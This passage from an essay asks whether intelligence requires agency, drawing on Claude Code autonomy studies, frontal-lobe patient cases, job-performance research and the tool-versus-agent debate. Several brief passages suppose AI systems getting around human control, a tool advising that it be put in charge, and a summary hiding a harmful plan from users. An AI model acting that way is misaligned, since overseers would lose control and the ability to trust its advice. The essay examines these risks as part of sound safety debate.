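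The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. She can treat it as an object or use it to feel her way, so an observer could count it as part of her surroundings or as part of her. Similarly, an observer can draw a learning program's boundary around its whole neural network or around only the last few layers. Which parts of a system are the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer includes in a causal model.

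Deciding whether a system has a goal is no easier. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees can seem to have that as its goal. The observer needs a further principle to exclude goals like that, such as Dennett's test of whether talking about a goal is useful. Whether a fixed rule that gives different responses to different inputs counts as adjusting behaviour depends on whether any change in response is enough or the rule itself has to change.

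If an observer draws the boundary around a model whose actions a person must approve, the model depends on someone outside it for permission. If the boundary also includes that person, the combined system needs nobody's permission. Similarly, a company's accounts department may need a manager's signature for every payment, while the company that contains them both pays its bills independently.

This is a good reason not to treat agency as a simple property of a machine, like its weight, but it doesn't show that others grant agency. Payments stop if the manager refuses to sign, but they continue if an observer redraws the boundary around the accounts department. Abel and colleagues also leave open whether intelligence requires agency. Intelligence might also depend on where the observer draws the boundary, as the example of the forklift and its driver suggests, in which case frame-dependence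 would be no reason to exclude agency from the definition of intelligence. Their argument is philosophical, without a formal proof or a precise definition of a reference frame.

### How users extend an agent's discretion

If people grant independence, researchers should be able to observe them doing it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions from Claude Code and from agents that other companies had built on Claude. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. For the other companies' agents, they could see only individual actions, and they analysed a random sample of 998,481 of these actions. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude classify the material instead of reading it themselves.

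Users gave Claude Code more freedom as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval about 20 percent of the time, rising to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users no longer checking each action in advance and instead stepping in when something went wrong. They let Claude do more work unsupervised but kept final authority.

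Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the increase may have come from users who took a while to change the setting.

Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth was smooth. If ability alone were responsible, Anthropic would have expected a jump with each new model. Anthropic concluded that models could already handle more autonomy than people were giving them, and called the difference a "deployment overhang".

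That is some of the best evidence for the view that others grant independence, but it has weaknesses. A long turn may reflect a harder task or a slower model as well as a more trusting user. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users was growing quickly. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The staff may well have intervened less because Claude needed less help, which would mean that its ability affected how much independence it got.

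The model also affects its own independence by deciding when to stop and ask. Anthropic trains Claude to ask about ambiguous requests, and found that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches. Anthropic concluded that the model, the user and the product together determine how much autonomy the model has.

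How much the model contributes is uncertain. Anthropic reported that Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it. But *SWE-chat* (2026), an analysis of real users' coding sessions, found that users interrupted more often (3.5 to 5.2 percent of turns) than Claude Code asked for clarification (3.0 to 3.2 percent).

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who made which decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what would count as finished, while Claude made about 80 percent of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Claude took about 12 actions per instruction from users who seemed expert in the task, compared with five for novices, and the difference remained after controlling for the model family and the kind of work. So Claude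 does more on its own for people who know what to ask for, even if its permissions haven't changed.

### Withholding independence on purpose

If independence and ability are separate, people can build a highly capable system and deliberately withhold some independence from it. Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face recommend this in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They describe five levels according to how much of a program's behaviour the model controls:

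1. The model produces text that has no effect on what the program does next.
2. It chooses between paths that a developer has written.
3. It chooses which tool to use and how.
4. It decides which step comes next and whether to continue.
5. It writes new code and runs it.

Mitchell and colleagues considered how these levels affect 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. More autonomy can make an agent more helpful and efficient. But an agent that can buy things from a user's bank account can also empty it, and errors can build up when nobody checks the intermediate steps. In 1980, American computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared warning systems and discovered the mistake.

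Mitchell and colleagues see no clear benefit in full autonomy, and say that if anyone develops AGI, humans should always keep some control over it. This advice presupposes, without showing, that a machine can be generally intelligent while someone else has authority over it. If final authority were a defining criterion of intelligence, an AGI under human control would be a contradiction. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that others expect any AGI to be fully autonomous. If those people are right, the only way to follow the advice is not to build AGI at all.

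Mitchell and colleagues' top level makes ability and permission look harder to separate than they are, because writing and running code involves both. A model that isn't allowed to run code will solve fewer problems, but it can still write the code, much as a surgeon who loses her licence still knows how to operate. Claude Code writes and runs code every day within limits that people set. Mitchell and colleagues oppose code that goes beyond such limits, and a developer can forbid that without making the model any worse at programming.

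### Permission that a system cannot use

Permission is useless to a system that can't act on it. If a bank gave a pocket calculator complete authority over its loans, the calculator still couldn't decide whether to approve one. Claude Code can work for most of an hour when its user stops approving each step, so it must have some capacity for self-direction that the calculator lacks and that permission alone doesn't explain.

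Some definitions of autonomy include both a system's abilities and its freedom from oversight. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses three levels of ability that the computer scientist Bernard Zeigler proposed in 1990. A system at the first level achieves objectives that others set, one at the second can also adapt to changes in its environment, and one at the third can develop its own objectives. The paper defines a fully autonomous AI as one that has reached the third level and has no responsible human oversight. Training might give a system the ability, but whether it is overseen depends on other people.

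Ferreira also considers ability. Before asking who has a mandate over a system, he asks whether it is an agent. An agent must perceive its situation, have commitments, weigh what matters, observe constraints and learn from feedback. A system that acts only when told can meet this minimum without being able to judge whether anything needs doing now.

He gives the example of an assistant that notices three things at once: a critical warning from a system at its user's work, a burst of family messages about a school event, and an alert that the user hasn't moved for hours. The warning should probably come first, and the school messages can wait unless they say that one of the children is on the way to hospital, in which case they should come first. An assistant that interrupts three times has noticed everything but judged badly, and more permission would not improve its judgement.

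Feng and colleagues let ability back in when they propose a way to test autonomy. An agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it succeeds often enough, it is at the observer level. If it fails, a person helps a little more in each round until it succeeds, and the amount of help determines its level. This measures what the agent can manage, whereas their design levels describe what its developers allow. An agent can work independently *and* successfully only up to the lower of the two:

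successful independence = min(level allowed, level managed)

Suppose an agent can manage level 4 but its developers allow only level 2. Raising the limit to level 4 would let it do more without help, but at level 5 it would fail with no one to help. Anthropic's "deployment overhang" amounts to the claim that, for many of its users, agents are allowed a lower level than they can manage.

A system might also take independence without others granting it. Colonies have won independence by war, and one reason Adewumi and colleagues give for human oversight is that AI systems may get around human control. Even then, independence would be a relation between the system and others, but the system's ability can change that relation, because a more capable system may be harder to overrule.

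These points suggest that the capacity to direct oneself, whether or not one is allowed to use it, is a better candidate for a criterion of intelligence than unsupervised execution or final authority. They don't establish either of those as a criterion. The office model has as much of this capacity on Monday as on Tuesday, so the argument from the changed setting doesn't count against the proposed criterion. An expert who stays silent on her employer's orders may have the capacity in full, but new orders would not help an expert who can't form a plan unprompted. Thinking about permissions can't settle whether anyone could lack that ability and still give superb answers, because that depends on how minds work.

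## Whether ability and self-direction come apart in people

Neurologists have treated people who lost much of their capacity to direct themselves, so medical evidence can help show whether such a person can still give superb answers. Many of these patients had damage to the *frontal lobes*, the front part of the brain. If independent decision-making is a defining criterion of intelligence, anyone who loses it should stop being intelligent, so one clear case of a person who lost it and stayed intelligent would refute the criterion. The opposite case, a person who became much less intelligent but still made all his own decisions, would not refute it.

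### An accountant who could no longer run his life

A patient known in the medical literature as EVR was a successful accountant of 35 when surgeons removed a large tumour that was pressing on both his frontal lobes. Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described the results in *Severe disturbance of higher cognition after bilateral frontal lobe ablation* (1985). Two years after the operation, he had a verbal IQ of 120, a performance IQ of 108 and a memory score of 140, on scales where the average is 100, according to *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man* (Loring and Meador, 2006). He also did well on a standard test for frontal damage, in which patients sort cards by a rule that the examiner changes without warning. *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox. A Scoping Review* (Newstead, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) gives his IQ as over 130, perhaps from a different test session.

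The patient went back to work after three months, then put his savings into a building partnership with a man his firm had dismissed. The business failed and he went bankrupt. He worked in a warehouse, managed a building and tried accounting again, but each employer fired him for lateness and disorganisation. Two marriages ended. In Eslinger and Damasio's account, quoted in *A study of the performance of patients with frontal lobe lesions* (Goel, Grafman and colleagues, 1997), he needed two hours to get ready in the morning, and before choosing a restaurant he drove to each one to see how busy it was.

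EVR's judgement was sound when examiners described other people's problems to him. He could discuss the economy and financial matters. One question concerned a psychiatrist who refused to treat a patient after learning that the man had eaten human flesh to stay alive. EVR answered that the psychiatrist's duty was to treat the illness, not to judge whether the patient deserved treatment.

EVR had trouble with small decisions, such as where to eat, but he made plenty of larger ones. He left a steady job, chose a business partner, married again, and tried to persuade a socialite to back a company that would drive wealthy people around the country in a motor home. He set his own goals, and nobody had the authority to overrule him. He had lost good judgement about his own affairs but not his independence, so his case is a poor example of intelligence without the power to decide. It does count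 against the assumption that someone who can say what ought to be done will be able to do it.

Doctors had overlooked this kind of damage before. In 1848, an explosion drove an iron bar through the head of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman. The surgeon Henry Bigelow examined him and declared him "quite recovered in faculties of body and mind". Of 14 discussions of Gage in American medical journals over the next 20 years, 11 followed Bigelow's account. Then Gage's doctor, John Harlow, reported that Gage's employers had refused to take him back, and that Gage kept devising plans and abandoning each for another. Nobody had given Gage an intelligence test, so his case can't show what happened to his abilities.

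Frontal damage doesn't always have such effects. Surgeons removed about a third of the frontal lobes of K.M., a young man with epilepsy, and his IQ rose from 83 to 94. Loring and Meador suspect that part of the gain came from using a different version of the test. He also became calmer, joined the army, and later had no trouble finding work or managing his money. His old injury had been disturbing the healthy tissue around it, and removing the damaged tissue seems to have helped. He kept both his intelligence and his self-direction, so his case doesn't show whether one can survive without the other.

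### Errands without reminders

In *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991), Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess studied three patients with frontal lobe injuries. All three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on a range of tests for frontal damage. But all three had severe difficulty when they had to organise several simple tasks for themselves over 15 to 30 minutes.

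In one test, the Multiple Errands Test, the patients went shopping. In the other, the Six Elements Test, they had to attempt all six tasks within a time limit while obeying rules about the order. There wasn't enough time to finish everything, so they had to stop one task and start another without a cue. *Personally salient, emotionally negative task contexts provoke goal neglect in depression* describes the patients as able to say that they were supposed to switch, but they switched less often than healthy people and broke more of the rules.

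Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and low motivation as explanations. They argued that the patients could form an intention but couldn't bring it back to mind later without an external cue. Someone with this problem might sincerely intend to phone her brother at three o'clock but would do it only if an alarm rang.

The patients failed at carrying out tasks without supervision. The examiner had set all the goals, so the tests didn't show whether the patients could choose their own. If their intelligence scores were accurate, a person can lose much of the ability to carry out tasks unsupervised and remain intelligent.

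Goel and colleagues gave a longer problem to ten men with frontal damage, eight of them wounded veterans of the Vietnam War. The men, whose average IQ was 101, had to advise a young couple who wanted to balance their budget, buy a home within two years, send their children to college in 15 to 20 years and retire in 35. They could ask the experimenter questions and have him do any calculations, but he didn't start discussions or suggest what to do next.

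The problem was *ill-structured*, meaning that it lacked information about the starting position, the goal or the permitted steps, all of which a well-structured puzzle specifies from the start. "Design a toy aeroplane" is another example, because it leaves open what the aeroplane is made of, whether it should fly, and whether one may copy a competitor's design.

The patients handled individual steps well enough, but their overall plans were poor. They had trouble judging their own progress when there was no officially right answer, and they always stopped before they had filled in the details and met all the goals. They also didn't take full advantage of being able to renegotiate many real constraints. Goel and colleagues matched the comparison group on age and education rather than IQ, so a difference in intelligence might explain part of the gap. The researchers saw no need to assume that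 the patients had lost a separate planning faculty, because difficulties that neurologists already recognised, including poor judgement about whether a plan is complete, could account for the results.

These men had trouble choosing means, and that trouble seems to be part of intelligence, since it takes reasoning to work out what a sound financial plan would include and to notice that a draft lacks it. The study therefore gives some support to the claim that intelligence requires choice of means, and suggests that a person with an average IQ score can still be weak at choosing them.

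### Patients who wait for someone else

In the 1980s, the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and his colleagues described patients who are the closest human counterpart to the expert in her chair. These patients had damage to the basal ganglia, clusters of cells deep in the brain that form circuits with the frontal lobes. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* describes the syndrome, loss of psychic self-activation, as an almost complete lack of initiative. Patients hardly move or speak spontaneously, and they report "mental emptiness". They tend to stay in the same place all day, according to *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy*.

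Outside stimulation can temporarily reverse the condition. Some patients show no cognitive impairment, so they can think normally when another person prompts them. Left alone, they carry out almost no tasks, and if their minds really are empty between prompts, they don't choose goals either. If carrying out tasks unsupervised or choosing goals were a defining criterion of intelligence, these patients would be intelligent only while someone was prompting them. This is a strong reason to reject both criteria.

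The evidence is weaker because the syndrome often comes with impaired planning and control of attention. *Disrupted Auto-Activation, Dysexecutive and Confabulating Syndrome Following Bilateral Thalamic and Right Putaminal* (De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues, 2008) describes a stroke patient who had both impairments and also produced false memories. The recovery that stimulation brings may be partial as well as temporary. If a patient needs a new prompt for every step of a problem, whoever prompts her contributes part of the solution.

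The patients had also spent decades acting for themselves before they fell ill, so their cases can't show that someone who had never acted on her own initiative could have acquired the same abilities. Two other patients, who both had frontal damage before they were 16 months old, suggest that early damage can prevent some kinds of learning. As adults they behaved worse than patients injured similarly later in life, and unlike EVR they couldn't correctly answer questions about social situations, presumably, Loring and Meador say, because they had never learned the answers. Two people are too few to establish why, and the brain injury may have impaired learning in ways unrelated to self-direction.

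A person can also keep the ability to choose goals but lose much of the ability to act on them unsupervised. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* describes patients who talk about their plans and often know what they want to do, but lack the drive to begin.

Another French neurologist, François Lhermitte, described patients who seemed to act on cues from their surroundings. He took two of them, a male engineer and a female former domestic worker, to a buffet with about 20 people. The engineer helped himself to food and orange juice, while the woman unstacked chairs, arranged the glasses and offered to serve. When Lhermitte quietly said "museum" in an apartment, the engineer began examining the paintings as if in a gallery. Both patients believed they were acting of their own accord, so people's feeling that they decided for themselves is poor evidence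 that they did.

Patients with a related condition, who copy an examiner's gestures or use any object within reach, also tend to have lower intelligence and poorer memory. This is what we would expect if independent decision-making were a defining part of intelligence, but it doesn't show that it is. An injury can damage two separate abilities because they depend on neighbouring tissue, as when a stroke both weakens an arm and impairs speech.

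### A loss of intelligence or a gap in the tests

The neurologist Marsel Mesulam suggested in 1986 that a doctor's office, where an examiner directs the patient, might provide enough structure to hide some patients' difficulties. Burgess and Gilbert later asked why patients who seem unimpaired in the office can be so handicapped in everyday life. If Mesulam was right, the tests may have missed a loss of intelligence.

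John Duncan, a British neuroscientist, proposed a reason why intelligence tests might miss the effects of frontal lobe damage. The tests measure both *fluid intelligence*, the ability to reason about new problems, and *crystallised intelligence*, the knowledge and skills a person has already acquired. *Binet's Error* summarises his argument that the frontal lobes set up and maintain the goals needed to solve new problems. A patient could lose part of that ability and still get a good IQ score from vocabulary and general knowledge. In *Fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (1995), Duncan, Burgess and Hazel Emslie reported three frontal patients with high conventional IQs who scored more than 20 points lower on a test of fluid intelligence.

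Duncan also studied *goal neglect*, in which people understand an instruction and can repeat it, but don't follow it. In his main task, pairs of letters and digits appear in quick succession. The person has to read out the letters on one side, ignore the digits, and switch sides when a certain symbol appears. Some patients with frontal lobe damage see the symbol but keep reading from the same side. *The effect of high-frequency rTMS over left DLPFC and fluid abilities* reports that older adults with lower fluid intelligence do this too. On Duncan's account, people can keep only so many of a task's requirements in mind at once, so they lose track of some when the instructions are complicated.

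Duncan's work on goal neglect is the best neurological evidence that self-direction and intelligence share a mechanism. But people with goal neglect fail to do what they are told. In Turing's terms, they lack discipline as much as initiative. A completely obedient servant must keep her employer's goals in mind for as long as a free person must keep her own. Duncan's work therefore supports counting the ability to maintain a goal as part of intelligence, but it gives no reason to require that the person chose the goal.

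Studies of larger groups of patients also suggest that frontal damage can lower fluid intelligence. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues, 2022) compared 227 patients with damage on one side of the brain with 165 healthy people on a difficult test of visual reasoning. Only the patients with frontal damage did worse than the healthy people. The average loss may be larger than such studies find, since the most severely affected people often can't take part. *Cognitive reserve and cognitive performance of patients with focal frontal lesions* left out 78 patients, 60 of whom had few or no test results because they couldn't cope with the tests.

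A loss of fluid intelligence can't explain every case, though. The patients in *An asymmetry in past and future mental time travel following vmPFC damage* had damage in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, close to where EVR's was, and all scored in the normal range on a similar test of visual reasoning.

In *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (2010), María Roca, Duncan and their colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of difficulty. They tested whether frontal patients still did worse than healthy people after adjusting for differences in fluid intelligence. If patients sort cards badly, but no worse than healthy people who are equally weak at reasoning, then their weak reasoning is enough to explain their sorting. If they do worse than those people, they have some further problem.

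Fluid intelligence explained the whole deficit in card sorting and in *verbal fluency*, which means listing as many words of a certain kind as possible in a short time. It didn't fully explain poor results at interpreting proverbs, recognising social blunders, or the Hotel Task. In the Hotel Task, which works like the Six Elements Test, participants have 15 minutes to try five jobs involved in running a hotel, and should divide their time evenly between them. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* (Roca, Manes and colleagues, 2014) reports that fluid intelligence also explains the deficit on a test in which people connect numbers and letters in alternating order.

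Other researchers have not found quite the same division. In *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory*, frontal patients still did worse at verbal fluency after the researchers adjusted for fluid intelligence. The result for open-ended tasks has more support. Burgess (2000), in *Strategy application disorder*, reported that people can fail at multitasking without failing at verbal fluency or card sorting, and vice versa. In *Ecological validity of a simplified version of the multiple errands shopping test* (2003), a simpler set of errands also distinguished patients from healthy people after the researchers adjusted for IQ.

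Some patients have a loss of fluid intelligence that a conventional IQ score doesn't reveal, and some have a further problem with organising themselves. Whether that further problem is a loss of intelligence depends partly on how broadly one uses the word. It seems to be a loss of ability, because Shallice and Burgess's patients were motivated, so the tests measured their maximal performance, and they still failed. Someone who thinks of intelligence as ability could add the Six Elements Test to an IQ test and give these patients a lower score, although the examiner would still set every goal.

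Laplane's purest cases are different, because the patients can think again when prompted. They seem to have lost the drive to use an ability they still have. If so, a better intelligence test wouldn't detect a deficit unless it gave marks for starting without being asked.

All of this evidence comes from a small number of patients. Newstead and colleagues screened 20,537 search results on people who do well in tests but badly in everyday life, and found only 28 relevant documents. Half of the academic ones were well over 30 years old, and many of the later articles cited the same few cases. Doctors are also more likely to write up a bankrupt accountant with a high IQ than a patient whose judgement and IQ both declined, so the published cases provide little evidence of how often judgement fails while IQ stays high. Burgess and Stuss (2017), in *Fifty Years of Prefrontal Cortex Research*, wrote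 that clinicians still desperately needed new ways to measure the abilities involved.

### What ability tests predict at work

Research on hiring covers far more people, nearly all of them healthy. Because employers use ability tests, psychologists can check how well people's performance on tasks set by an examiner predicts their performance in a job, where they have to decide more for themselves.

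In *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998), Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarised 85 years of research and put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance, which supervisors usually rated, at 0.51. At that correlation, if scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the higher-scoring of two applicants will turn out to be the better worker about 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

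Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimate to 0.31 in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022). That makes the higher scorer the better worker about 60 percent of the time. The main disagreement is over a statistical correction. Employers can observe the performance only of people they hired. If they hired high scorers, the scores of their staff are closer together than those of the applicants, which makes the correlation among staff too low. The standard correction is

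corrected *r* = *ur* / √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1))

where *r* is the correlation among staff and *u* is the spread of the applicants' scores divided by the spread of the staff's. With *r* = 0.25 and *u* = 1.5, the corrected figure is 0.36. But many studies tested people who already had the job and whom the employer had not selected with that test. For them, *u* should be close to 1, and Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had applied a correction that was much too large.

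On either estimate, more able people tend to perform better at work, but most of the differences in performance have other causes. Squaring the correlation shows that a test accounts for 26 percent of the variation in performance on Schmidt and Hunter's figure and about 10 percent on Sackett and colleagues'. Self-direction might account for some of the rest, along with experience, health, luck and the supervisor's opinion of the worker. The correlation can't show whether self-direction is a separate quality or a part of intelligence that the tests leave out.

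### Complex jobs and jobs with discretion

If self-direction and intelligence were closely connected, one might expect ability to matter more in jobs that leave more to the worker. John and Ronda Hunter (1984), in *Validity and Utility of Alternative Predictors of Job Performance*, found that ability tests predicted performance better in more complex jobs. Schmidt and Hunter give these figures:

| Type of job | Correlation with ability | How often the higher scorer is the better worker |
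|---|---|---|
| Professional and managerial | 0.58 | 70 percent |
| Complex technical | 0.56 | 69 percent |
| Medium complexity | 0.51 | 67 percent |
| Semi-skilled | 0.40 | 63 percent |
| Unskilled | 0.23 | 57 percent |

The last column is calculated from the correlations, again assuming bell curves. Sackett and colleagues' objection applies to these figures too, so they are all probably too high. If they are too high by a similar proportion, the order is still right.

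Complexity and discretion often go together in a job, but they are different things. Simultaneous interpreters do very demanding mental work, yet have no say in what the speaker talks about. A night watchman's job is simple, though he may go for months without seeing his manager. The table therefore shows that ability matters more when the work is harder to think through, but not whether it matters more when people are freer to decide.

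Frederick Morgeson, Kelly Delaney-Klinger and Monica Hemingway (2005) measured job autonomy directly in *The Importance of Job Autonomy, Cognitive Ability, and Job-Related Skill for Predicting Role Breadth and Job Performance*. Employees with more autonomy, ability or skill treated a wider range of tasks as part of their job. Together, the three accounted for 23 percent of the differences in this role breadth, and employees with broader roles performed better. Ability and autonomy each helped to predict role breadth, which fits the idea that ability is a quality of the person and autonomy a feature of the job, but the results don't show whether ability matters more when a job has more autonomy.

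Murray Barrick and Michael Mount (1993) found in a study of 146 managers that conscientiousness, a personality trait, predicted performance better in jobs with more autonomy. That makes sense, because a careless manager can do less damage if someone checks his work. So when employers give people discretion, part of what they need may be reliability rather than intelligence.

### The time-span of discretion

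Elliott Jaques, a Canadian psychoanalyst, studied management at the Glacier Metal Company in London. In *Measurement of Responsibility* (1956), he divided work into a prescribed part, which a person must do in a certain way, and a discretionary part, which requires judgement. He graded jobs by their *time-span of discretion*, roughly the longest time someone could keep making slightly poor decisions before a manager was bound to find out.

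A clerk whose manager reads her letters every evening has a time-span of less than a day, even if some of the letters are hard to write. A buyer who orders next winter's coats in March may have a time-span of almost a year, because nobody can tell whether she chose well until the coats have sold or failed to sell. In Jaques's later scheme, the lowest grade of work has a time-span of up to three months, and the next has one of up to a year. The seventh grade, at the head of a very large company, has a time-span of 20 to 50 years.

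Jaques reported that people whose jobs had the same time-span named similar salaries as fair, even if they did quite different work. Later tests of this had mixed results. He also believed that people differ in the longest time-span they can handle, and that this capacity grows at a predictable rate through adult life. If he was right about that, the capacity to work without review would be much like a mental ability, and employers would have good reason to look for it.

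However, his measure applies to the job. If the clerk's manager starts reading her letters only once a month, her time-span becomes much longer, although she is no more capable.

Jaques's idea that people differ in how long they can work well without review is easier to test with patients than in offices. The Six Elements Test tests this on a small scale by giving everyone the same tasks and the same 15 minutes, without reminders. Shallice and Burgess's patients did badly on it despite good intelligence scores, so an ordinary IQ test can miss a severe limit of this kind. Healthy people rarely do so badly. Testing whether they also differ in this way, independently of fluid intelligence, would require tasks that last weeks or months.

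## Whether a system can become highly intelligent without choosing its actions

The evidence from brain-injured patients leaves open whether anyone could become intelligent without ever acting. A condition can be necessary in practice without being part of a definition, as practising is for playing the violin well. Some writers on AI think intelligence depends on independence in a similar way, and that a machine that never chose its actions would fall behind one that did.

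### Tools and agents

The argument grew out of a dispute about safety. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) for neglecting the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". His example, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which he called "far more intelligent than I am when it comes to planning routes". Google Maps compares routes and displays the best one, but the driver decides whether to take it.

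*Tools versus agents*, an early response, quotes Karnofsky's two-step descriptions of tools and agents. Both first calculate which action would best achieve some aim. A tool then explains the result to its user, whereas an agent carries out the action. On this account, all the intelligence is in the calculation, so programmers can build an intelligent system that doesn't carry out the actions it identifies.

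Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that researchers had already considered such systems, which he called planning oracles, and that building one safely would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent. One difficulty is that users can't always judge a plan from a summary. *Tools versus agents* gives the example of a system that is asked how to prevent human suffering and finds two plans, one of which is to kill everybody. Users would reject that plan if they understood it, but a summary might leave out the part they would object to.

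*Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool is one of its owner's most capable resources, so the best plan the tool can find may be to put itself in charge. If a delivery firm asked its software how to cut delays, the software might advise the firm to let it run the depot. The firm could still refuse, and refusing would not make the software less intelligent.

### The argument that agents will think better

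Karnofsky assumed that a tool could be as intelligent as an agent. The independent writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, denies this. The argument has four steps:

1. People want results more than advice, so they will prefer systems that act.
2. Finding an answer also involves choices, such as which data to gather, what to compute and when to stop.
3. A system that learns to make those choices well will learn and reason better than one that follows a fixed procedure.
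4. So the best agents will be more intelligent than the best tools as well as more useful, and competition will favour them.

People have good reasons to let a system act without their approval. A person who asks for directions wants to arrive, and waiting for human approval takes time. If a person accounts for half the time that a trading decision takes, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. Gwern also describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of engines. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the engine to check for blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters left most of the play to engines and chose among their suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

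But preferring systems that act doesn't show that those systems think better. Many travellers prefer a taxi to a map even when the driver knows the city no better than the mapmaker.

The steps about learning are more relevant. Suppose a system has to find the temperature, between 0 and 100 degrees, at which a glue fails, to within a tenth of a degree. Each test shows whether the glue holds at one temperature. If somebody picks the temperatures at random, the system will need about a thousand tests. If the system chooses them itself, it can start at 50 degrees and halve the remaining range each time. Ten tests are then enough, because ten halvings divide the range by 1,024. Gwern cites savings of this size from research on *active learning*, in which a system asks for the data it expects to learn most from.

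For some skills, data collected without choosing actions may be almost useless. A record of a robot arm's random movements may not contain a single successful grip, so a system trained on it would have no success to learn from. An agent that chooses its movements can try its best one so far, see how close it came and improve on it. Gwern also points to AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, which reached professional level by predicting human moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

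Gwern also offers a "trivial proof" that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act, which makes it a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Gwern acknowledges that the two could be equally good.

The proof also doesn't account for the training needed to learn to act. A musician who plays both the piano and the organ can always choose to play only the piano, but may play it worse than someone who has practised nothing else. Gwern calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, and accepts that training systems to make all these choices can take far more computing power. Gwern argues that the extra computing power is worthwhile in the end, especially on hard problems.

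### Inner and outer choices

Most of Gwern's examples are *inner choices*, which a system makes about what to compute next, rather than *outer choices* about what to do in the world.

| What the system chooses | Example | What the choice changes |
|---|---|---|
| What to compute | Looking longer at a blurred part of a photograph | The calculation |
| How to train | Studying the stored examples it finds hardest | The system |
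| How to design a system | Adding a layer to a neural network | The system or its successor |
| Which new data to request | Asking for a test at 50 degrees | What somebody does next, if they agree |
| What to do in the world | Moving a robot arm | The surroundings |

Gwern denies that there is a sharp boundary between a program and its surroundings. Google Maps only displays routes, but so many drivers follow them that it changes the traffic. However, a program can have an effect without choosing it, just as a weather forecast may empty a beach even though nobody issued it for that purpose.

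The request for data is the most useful case because it divides the work. The system can name the temperature while a technician heats the glue, and she can refuse if the test is dangerous. The system still needs only ten tests, so it keeps most of the advantage Gwern describes without acting on the world or having final authority over what is done. Similarly, the expert in her chair could ask for a second scan from another angle and leave the decision to the hospital. This arrangement works less well for a robot arm, since no technician could carry out thousands of tiny movements on request.

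The essay therefore makes a good case that a highly intelligent system needs inner choices, which are a kind of choice of means. Its case for outer choices is weaker. It shows that acting can make learning faster, sometimes much faster, but it doesn't rule out that a system could learn the same things from somebody else's actions.

### Services with limited tasks

The engineer Eric Drexler doubted that AI would need agents with broad goals. His 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* describes advanced AI as a collection of services, each of which does a limited task with limited time and resources. One might translate a document, another might design a pump, and others might develop new services when people need them. Together, the services could cover almost any task, though none would have a broad goal of its own.

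Drexler's view leaves room for reinforcement learning, since a service could learn by trial and error and then do only the job it was built for. In Gwern's summary, Drexler claims that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency. Drexler thought agents could still be harmful, and *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that he does not mean "to disregard agent-focused concerns".

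His proposal separates wide ability from wide discretion, but someone or something has to coordinate the services. If people do it, they may become the slow step that Gwern describes. If another service does it, that service has to keep track of a long project and decide what happens next, which is much of what people want from an agent. Since 2019, developers have instead mostly built single models that can do many kinds of task, although users often give those models limited jobs.

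### A machine that only explains and predicts

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more radical alternative to agents, called "Scientist AI", which would explain what it observes and estimate probabilities without having goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues argue that it could be highly capable, because understanding the world is different from trying to change it. Their example is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but can't act on the world.

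That patient is a good example of intelligence without outward action, but she still makes inner choices. She can decide to think about her childhood or work through a chess problem. Laplane's patients, who reported empty minds when nobody prompted them, seem to have also lost much of the ability to choose their thoughts.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages in which the system should work. In the first, software splits documents into statements and marks most of them as claims that somebody made, not as facts. Suppose a drug has a 50 percent chance of being safe, and its manufacturer would call it safe 95 percent of the time if it were and 90 percent of the time if it weren't. After the manufacturer calls it safe, the probability that it is safe rises only to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.45), or about 51 percent. A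 model that imitated the manufacturer would say that the drug was safe.

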